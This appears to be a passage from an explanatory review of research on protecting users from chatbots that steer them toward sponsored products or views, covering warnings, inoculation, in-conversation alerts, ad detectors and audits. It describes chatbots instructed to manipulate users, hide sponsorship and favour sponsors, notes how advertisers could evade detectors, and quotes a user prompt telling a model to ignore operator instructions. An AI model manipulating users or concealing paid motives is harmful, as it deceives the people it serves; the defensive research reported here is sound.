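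The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, and the data fit anything from a 2.35-point fall to a 0.69-point rise. That is encouraging, but someone can trust AI in general and still discount everything in the conversation after a warning.

Orchinik and Rand do not report whether participants noticed the steering. Warned people may have recognised one-sided arguments, or they may have kept their opinions without examining the arguments. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the warning would still help a week later. Every chatbot had instructions to persuade, so the experiments don't show how warned people would treat an honest one.

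### When the chatbot is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, come closer to testing that case. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds while it tried to correct a mistaken belief about economic policy that each participant actually held. Beforehand, some participants read a short message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their political party.

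According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, the stronger version of this message reduced the chatbot's influence by 28% and the milder version by roughly 23%, although the conversations still changed people's minds substantially. In the transcripts, people who had read a message about bias pushed back more and were less receptive. Wood and Quinn describe this kind of resistance, but here it left people keeping more of a false belief.

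Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, the message accuses the model of opposing the reader's own party. A calmer warning might do less damage to honest advice. Still, the experiment shows that people can resist a chatbot because of what they have heard about it, even when it gives them a correction they need. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's answers, or a company that sells a rival, could exploit this.

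The downside of a warning also depends on how common steering is. Suppose one shopping assistant in ten steers its users, and a warning makes people discount all ten equally. For every conversation in which the warning protected someone, it would make good advice less useful in nine others. The warning might still be worthwhile if steering does much more harm than honest advice does good, but the size of the reduction alone doesn't show whether that is true.

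### Practice against weakened examples

Inoculation takes its name from vaccination. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire exposed people to weak versions of an argument so they could resist a stronger one later. Newer programmes mostly teach people to recognise techniques, which is more practical because nobody can prepare for every argument. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos about techniques common in misinformation, such as emotionally manipulative language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. For the woman with the cat, a similar video might show an assistant describing one vacuum cleaner warmly and its rival in a single flat sentence.

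People can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at judging what is true. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five studies with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Participants watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation and then judged headlines. The headlines were based on real examples of true and false news, and only some used emotional manipulation. The video helped people identify the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

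This makes sense, because true stories can have manipulative headlines and false ones can sound calm. When the researchers combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, people did judge truth better, but they improved by believing more of the true headlines. For a shopper, the equivalent prompt might be a reminder to compare the two products' prices and features. That would direct her attention to the decision, which a lesson about sales tactics might not do.

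Researchers also dispute whether inoculation makes people more discerning or only more suspicious. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes how the dispute developed. Early studies mostly reported that people identified more misinformation after training, without accounting for how often they also called true news false. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several of those studies with signal detection theory and found that people had become readier to call news false but no better at telling false news from true. An independent study reached a similar conclusion the following year.

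Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that training games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious of everything. In terms of the bookshop calculation, the training raised d′ and left c about the same.

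Stafford finds this fairly persuasive, but points out that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If those experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of being false, adding more of them doesn't remove it. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered experiment in India, also found that participants were no better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones after playing Bad News than before. In the game, players learn how misinformation works by producing it.

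Obvious signs would be an even bigger problem in training people to resist chatbots. Fake news is at least false, but the flight-booking assistants and the bookshop's chatbots steered people with almost no demonstrable lies. Shoppers taught to look for superlatives might do well on a test full of them, yet have little protection against a phrase like "a more basic alternative".

If training does work, people may need reminders to keep the benefit. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes experiments on follow-up sessions. In the last video-based experiment, a session that helped people remember the lesson preserved all of the original effect after 30 days. Rewatching the video preserved about 86%, as did a session that stressed the threat of misinformation. For a similar game-based programme, the benefit of follow-up sessions could have been due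 to chance. A shopping website could easily repeat a short reminder, although customers might soon stop reading it.

### Learning how a chatbot works by playing one

Training can also cover how language models work rather than persuasion tactics. For *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues built a scored tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, then imitate example answers, then choose which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. The tutorial also has players produce persuasive messages, for example to encourage weight loss, so it partly resembles inoculation.

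A total of 274 people in the US either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o:

| What the chatbot promoted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the game |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to the charity Save the Children | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Giving the chatbot money for no particular cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A "Featured" hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
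| All three together | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall difference is statistically significant after adjusting for people's background (p = 0.045), but none of the three separate differences is. The gap in the bottom row is also slightly too large, because a larger share of the people who played the game happened to get the money request, which few people agreed to. Giving each scenario the same weight in both groups reduces the gap from about 11 percentage points to about 9. Participants also knew the payments were imaginary, although the researchers asked them to behave as if the money were real.

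The hotel scenario is the closest to the woman's problem. People who had played the game spent longer with the booking assistant (9.5 minutes, compared with 7.0) and felt more strongly that they had enough information to decide. They also rated the assistant as more persuasive, even though fewer of them chose a hotel it featured, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the game encouraged them to ask more before deciding.

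The game did not make people feel better at noticing AI influence. After the tutorial, players rated their ability to realise when AI was influencing them at 5.53 out of 7, compared with 5.42 in the video group, a difference that could easily be chance. Players' overall rating of their own AI knowledge did rise, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. So if the game protected people, it isn't clear from these questionnaires how. The share who donated to Save the Children also fell, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulation or a legitimate appeal.

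### Why a warning seemed to do so little in the bookshop

In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. This seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result. To compare them, it helps to ask how much of the chatbot's push the warning removed. In the neutral chat, where the sponsored book came first but the chatbot did not argue for it, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book. Using that as the baseline:

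push without a warning: 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 percentage points

push with a warning and labels: 55.5 − 26.8 = 28.7 percentage points

reduction: 1 − 28.7 / 34.4 ≈ 17%

The reduction is not statistically significant. The warning and labels might have done anything from removing 44% of the push to making it about 12% stronger. Orchinik and Rand's margin of error starts at 36.8%, so the two ranges overlap, and the true effects may be closer together than the estimates of 17% and 48%.

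The gap between the bookshop and the political experiments may still be real. Disclosure also failed to protect people from the bank's chatbot and the biased writing assistant. Researchers have not tested the following explanations for the gap.

Perhaps people can defend an opinion more easily than a choice between unfamiliar products. Someone who supports the death penalty can resist a chatbot by remembering her reasons and keeping her answer. A customer who has to pick one of five unfamiliar novels has no earlier answer to keep.

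Another difference is that Orchinik and Rand recorded small movements on a scale, while the bookshop recorded a single choice. Suppose the woman likes the Tarn and the Pell equally, and the assistant's praise makes the Tarn 20 points more appealing to her on a 100-point scale. A warning that halves this effect still leaves the Tarn 10 points ahead, so she buys it anyway. Orchinik and Rand's kind of measure would show that the warning cut the steering by half, but the sales figures would show the same purchase with or without it.

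The subject matter may also play a part. People may be more willing to resist someone who attacks their politics than a shop that recommends a book, since they expect shops to promote things. In Wood and Quinn's review, warnings had almost no effect on average when the topic mattered little to people. The bookshop's customers may have cared little about their choice, since most preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. If the subject matter does play a part, a warning might help more with a $189 vacuum cleaner than with a free novel.

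Finally, the warnings differed in content. The bookshop's customers learned which books the chatbot would promote. Orchinik and Rand's participants learned that a chatbot might steer them by presenting information selectively and stressing one side. In their second experiment, also knowing which side the chatbot was on made no significant further difference. Perhaps it is the description of the method that helps, because it gives people something to look for in the reply. Researchers could test this by giving the two warnings to different customers of the same bookshop, without labels on the books.

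## Alerts during the conversation and tools that check the answer

A user who sees a warning before the conversation starts may have forgotten it by the time she reads about a product. A just-in-time alert appears during the conversation, beside the reply that looks suspicious. Other tools depend less on the user's judgement. Software can search a reply for advertising, a better-worded request can make the assistant lay out the alternatives, and outsiders can ask the assistant the same question hundreds of times.

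### Making people stop and think

Just-in-time alerts draw on research into overreliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. One proposed fix is to explain the advice so that people can see where it fails. Another is cognitive forcing, which makes people pause or commit to their own answer before they accept the advice. It comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist can interrupt a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too soon.

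Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient richest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient to remove three times out of four. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing versions, participants saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The difference showed when the AI was wrong:

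| Version | Removed the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice with an explanation | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing helped, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion (26% with forcing, 30% without).

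Forcing also made almost no difference over the whole set of questions. Participants removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough estimate and the drop could be chance, but it would be expected if forcing makes people a little more doubtful of all the AI's advice.

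Participants tended to trust and like the AI less in the versions where they were best at resisting its mistakes. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others. A retailer selling vacuum cleaners has little reason to add a 30-second wait that could make customers like the shop less.

Explanations work better when they make a mistake easy to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the explanation made the AI's error most obvious, participants followed the wrong advice 0% of the time on average. Explanations that took a lot of effort to check protected people much less.

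A good explanation can show where a wrong route through a maze hits a wall. But the shopping assistant could explain its choice of the Tarn without making any errors, so the woman would have no mistake to find in the explanation.

Later research gives further reasons for caution about forcing. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three kinds of forcing tried in a 2026 experiment with 373 people reduced a biased AI's influence on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which partial explanations, meant to make people finish the reasoning themselves, protected people less than complete ones did. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and notes that physicians can suffer from "alert fatigue" when systems interrupt them too often.

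### An alert from a cartoon dog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog to test alerts in a live conversation. A cartoon dog sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate program detects manipulation. The alert names the suspected type, such as flattery or favouring a brand. It also includes a question about the reply the user has just read, but doesn't tell the user what to choose.

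To find a suitable program, the researchers tested nine freely downloadable language models on conversations containing manipulation at known points. The best was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose labels matched the script for 92% of replies. In the experiment itself, the match fell to about 80%, with more false alarms than missed manipulative replies.

The 150 participants planned their Paris trip and researched their presentation in one of five groups of 30. All of them talked to the same manipulative chatbot. At ten points, just after a manipulative reply, they had to choose between two named options or accept or decline a suggestion. The researchers recorded how often they chose what the chatbot wanted and how often they flagged its manipulative replies:

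| Group | Followed the chatbot | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Read about the five types of manipulation beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Read about them and wrote an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alerts significantly reduced compliance compared with no help. The effect was clearest when the chatbot praised a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts. No group flagged significantly more manipulative replies than the group without help. The groups also gave similar answers when asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been.

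Compliance fell by 18 points, but with 30 people per group, the true fall could be anything from about 8 to 28 points. The other comparisons are less certain. The two groups that read about manipulation followed the chatbot about 12 points less often than the group without help. This difference narrowly missed significance, and a larger experiment might confirm it. The 9-point difference between the two kinds of alert could be chance, so the experiment did not establish that requiring a written answer makes an alert worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing an answer may use up attention that people need for judging the reply, but they did not measure attention.

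Following the chatbot less often also may not have meant deciding better. The hotel had an objectively better alternative, but in the flattery test the chatbot praised the user's taste and then made an ordinary suggestion. Someone who declined it because the dog barked resisted the flattery but may have missed a good restaurant. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as refusals. People left 54 of the 300 choices at the ends of the two tasks unanswered, so if those with alerts skipped more of them, the alerts would look more effective than they were.

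### Showing people the hidden motive

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave people much more information about how a chatbot was steering them. Each of the 488 participants, all in the US, chose a subject they had no strong beliefs about, such as how to manage money. They then sent at least seven messages to a chatbot with a hidden harmful objective, such as pushing them towards risky investments. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and could use 17 manipulative tactics.

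About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click to highlight the manipulative phrase and read which tactic it used, how it might affect them and what hidden motive it might serve. A summary laid out like a nutrition label showed the share of replies that were manipulative.

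The design came partly from interviews with 12 people who tried an early version. They rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat because it held too much information, but they found short tags useful. One person, who had sensed the pushing without knowing how it worked, said the tags made it "more apparent".

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a statement was on a 100-point scale. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's side, and those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less:

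1 − 3.3 / 15.3 ≈ 78%

After adjusting for differences between subjects, Smith and colleagues estimated the reduction at 12.1 points, with a margin of error from 7.9 to 16.3. So DISARM prevented at least about half of the shift and possibly all of it. People who used it also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.51, compared with 5.02). Their stated intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics.

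DISARM's tags came from plans that the researchers made the chatbot write before each reply, stating which tactic and motive it would use. Shoppers would not have this advantage, since a retailer is unlikely to give a browser extension its shopping assistant's plans.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them and a language model each labelled 100 replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, and between 0.01 and 0.11 when the model was compared with them. The team gave up on the classifier. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what alerts can do when they are based on prior knowledge of how the chatbot is steering, and a tool that had to work this out would do worse.

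It is also unclear which part of DISARM caused its effect. The notice in the middle of the conversation may have been enough by itself, with the tags and explanations adding little. An experiment that gave some people only the notice would test this.

### How people answered back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages that DISARM's users sent into 16 kinds of response, which form five groups. A message could belong to more than one:

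| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
| Told the chatbot how to answer | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

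Even when tags named the manipulation, people disputed what the chatbot said roughly six times as often as they questioned why it said it. That makes sense if they wanted an answer to their question, because arguing about the evidence might produce one.

The 40.5% probably makes DISARM's users look more passive than they were. The first alert appeared after the third reply, so users sent about 714 of their 1,927 messages (37%) before seeing one. The researchers did not sort the messages of people who used the ordinary window, so there is no way to tell whether DISARM made people push back more or only changed how they judged what they read.

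People who carried on without resisting tended to move further towards the chatbot's side (a correlation of 0.28). Those who argued or expressed doubt tended to move less, while challenging the chatbot's motives had no clear link with which way people moved. These correlations can't show which responses work, because people the chatbot hasn't persuaded are more likely to argue with it.

### What would happen with an honest chatbot

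Neither experiment included a chatbot that wasn't steering anyone, so an alert that made people reject everything would have looked like a complete success. By the end of the DISARM experiment, after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM.

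AI Watchdog's error counts give some idea of what an honest chatbot would face. In the group with dismissible alerts, the program missed an average of 1.27 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised 4.07 alarms over the other 18 replies:

correct alerts: 8.73 of 10, or 87%

alerts on ordinary replies: 4.07 of 18, or 23%

A typical participant therefore saw about 13 alerts in 28 replies, including four on replies where the script did not call for manipulation. Some of those four alerts may have been correct, because the chatbot chose its own wording, but the two researchers who checked a sample found manipulation in only 2% of such replies.

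If the same rates held for an honest assistant, the dog would bark at more than one reply in five. If a chatbot manipulated its users in one reply out of 100, the dog would bark correctly at about 87 of every 10,000 replies and wrongly at about 2,240, so roughly 4% of the alerts would be right. People would soon ignore the alerts, as they do with security warnings that appear too often, or would distrust a chatbot that deserved their trust.

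### Whether people simply obeyed the alert

A participant who sees a barking dog or a tag marked "manipulative" can guess what the researchers hope she will do. She may then choose the other hotel, or move her slider less, without thinking harder about the advice. The AI Watchdog results fit this explanation well, because alerts changed what people chose without changing how much manipulation they reported. The results also fit a more favourable explanation, that the alert made people look again at the two hotels and notice the price.

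People don't follow every signal from a computer. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to call medical help or the police for someone in a mental health crisis. Some received advice from an AI that was biased against African-American and Muslim men. When the AI recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for those men. When it only flagged a feature of the case, they made the same unbiased decisions they would have made without it.

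This suggests that an alert should describe the reply and leave the choice to the user, as AI Watchdog's does. But an alert too weak to mislead people might not help them either. Researchers could show alerts at random to test whether people are using better judgement or just obeying the alert. If people rejected good suggestions as readily as bad ones whenever an alert appeared, they would be obeying it. A first step would be to compare the choices that AI Watchdog's participants made after some of the ordinary replies, which the program sometimes flagged by mistake.

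If people obeyed every alert, whoever runs the monitor would have considerable power over them. Suppose the Pell's maker offered shoppers a free browser extension that flagged praise for the Tarn but not praise for the Pell. Each alert might be justified, yet the extension would steer people towards the Pell. Honest mistakes can do harm too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of a live fact-checker that helped people judge truth overall, but could turn them away from accurate information when the checker was wrong.

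The researchers describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion, and want independent auditors to check both the monitor and the chatbot. They also want the monitor to run on the user's own device, because it has to read every message and could learn which users trust AI most and are easiest to steer. Their prototype sent conversations to their server, but it used a freely downloadable model so that later versions wouldn't have to.

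### Software that finds advertisements

An ad detector has a narrower purpose than AI Watchdog. It looks for product promotion in the text and could then highlight or remove it, as ad blockers do on web pages. Two measures of how well it works are recall, the share of ad-containing replies that it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, built the first large collection of AI search answers with advertisements written into them. They gathered 11,303 answers from Microsoft Copilot and another AI search engine, YouChat, and had GPT-4 work advertisements into copies of about 6,000 of them. They then trained two small language models to recognise the altered sentences. The better one reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. GPT-4, which had written the advertisements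 but had no special training in recognising them, reached 0.48 and 0.77.

The small models detected advertisements partly by recognising GPT-4's usual phrasing. When a product didn't fit naturally into an answer, GPT-4 often introduced it with a phrase such as "for those who", which appeared in 399 of the advertisements. An advertiser could evade a detector that relied on such phrases by changing the chatbot's instructions.

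Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested this by playing the advertiser. They trained seven detectors on an existing collection of advertisements, then had newer models write advertisements in unfamiliar styles. Some were overt and others covert, and some appealed to emotion while others gave rational reasons. Covert advertisements with rational reasons were the hardest for most detectors:

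| Detector | Recall on familiar advertisements | Recall on covert, rational ones by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| BERT, labelling each word | 0.983 | 0.905 |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 0.977 | 0.808 |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 0.926 | 0.592 |
| Random forest, a much simpler program | 0.914 | 0.430 |

The best detector scored at least 0.988 in every style. Its precision was 0.995, which implies about ten false alarms in 4,316 answers without an inserted advertisement. If one answer in 100 contained an advertisement, the detector would find about 99 of the 100 advertisements in every 10,000 answers and raise about 22 false alarms. That error rate is low enough to be useful, unlike AI Watchdog's on the same assumption. But the random forest, which would run most easily on a phone, missed more than half of the covert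 advertisements.

The best detector was less accurate at finding where an advertisement began and ended. On the hardest style, it exactly marked only about 69% of the product names, advertisers and promotional passages. A blocker that relied on it would sometimes leave part of an advertisement behind or delete part of the answer.

These figures come from answers into which a model had inserted advertisements while leaving the rest unchanged, so the detector had an added passage to find. Heineking and colleagues plan to test answers that a model writes to serve the advertiser from the start. The shopping assistant's reply is of this kind. A detector might flag the praise for the Tarn's brush but miss the faint praise for the Pell and the missing prices.

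Even perfect detection of advertising language would not show who had paid. Schmidt and colleagues had three people examine 50 answers in which GPT-4 had wrongly reported an advertisement. At least two of them agreed with GPT-4 in 26 cases. Nobody had inserted an advertisement into those answers, but the search engines had apparently copied the tone of the companies' own websites. Someone who wants to block promotional language may not consider these mistakes, but for someone who wants to know whether the retailer earns a commission, they are false alarms that better software won't remove.

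### Asking for a comparison table

A user can also try to undo the steering by changing her request. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four additions to the user's message in the flight-booking experiment, while keeping the operator's instruction to favour sponsored airlines in the system prompt. It ran 100 trials per condition on each of ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models.

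| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

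The last request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, and it is only about thirty tokens (word fragments that language models process) long. It also worked better than having the operator instruct the model. When the researchers told GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only for the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

The table may have contributed little, since the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. That instruction alone cut the rate for the ten models to 2.4%. Measuring the table's effect would have required a request for a table that didn't say which flight to pick.

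Price was also the right thing to ask about in this experiment, because the two flights had similar schedules. The woman with the cat needs more than a low price, because the cheapest vacuum cleaner might be useless on cat hair. A table could help her if it showed both prices and how well each model picks up cat hair. But an operator could leave the Pell out of the catalogue, or have the assistant fill the table with features on which the Tarn is better. She would do better to name the columns herself and ask for every model under $200, though she would need to know which features matter.

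No human shoppers took part, and the twelve models did not include Claude, Gemini or Grok. The operator's instruction was also mild. A retailer could go further and tell its assistant to refuse comparisons, though customers could then notice the refusal. The paper recommends teaching people to ask for tables. Unlike a warning, this advice doesn't require customers to decide whether to be suspicious. They can ask every time, because asking does no harm if the assistant is honest.

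### Testing the assistant from outside

A consumer group or regulator can do what a single customer can't, and collect many answers to the same question. If one version of an assistant puts a product first with probability p₁ and another does so with probability p₂, a standard formula gives the number of replies an auditor needs from each:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance. In the example of the retailer whose instruction raised the Tarn from 40% to 85%, 15 replies from each version would be enough. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the auditor would need about 385 from each, which is still easy to collect.

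Finding the right comparison is harder, because an outsider can't switch off the commission. An auditor could rent the same model from its developer and run it without the retailer's system prompt, but removing the prompt may also remove honest information about stock and returns. Or she could swap the two products' names in a list of specifications and see whether the recommendation follows the name or the features. A preference for the name would be suspicious, although the assistant might also prefer a famous brand that pays nothing. An audit can show that an assistant favours the Tarn, but finding out why would require the retailer's contracts or system prompt.

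Auditors can also miscount the results. They usually have another language model classify the replies to avoid reading thousands of them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three models classified the same 1,000 replies, and the resulting rates of sponsored recommendations were 47%, 65% and 71%. Their classifications differed even more on whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship, which requires more interpretation.

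The researchers also found errors that produced believable but badly wrong results. One judge ran out of room to answer, and the software recorded its empty replies as "unclear", which made the rate of sponsored recommendations look like 4.7%. Another error let the judge see the model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. The judge therefore counted the model as having told the customer about them, and the share of replies that concealed the sponsorship was measured at 3%, when the original experiment had found about 96%. Either error would have led an auditor to clear the assistant. Publishing the replies lets others catch such errors, and having people read a sample of them would probably have exposed both.

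Even a correct test result may become outdated. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of the new trials, whereas the original results implied about 71%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had updated the model in between. A retailer can also rewrite its system prompt quickly, so auditors would have to repeat their tests. They would also have to pose as different customers, because the flight-booking models recommended the sponsored fare more often to people who seemed well off.
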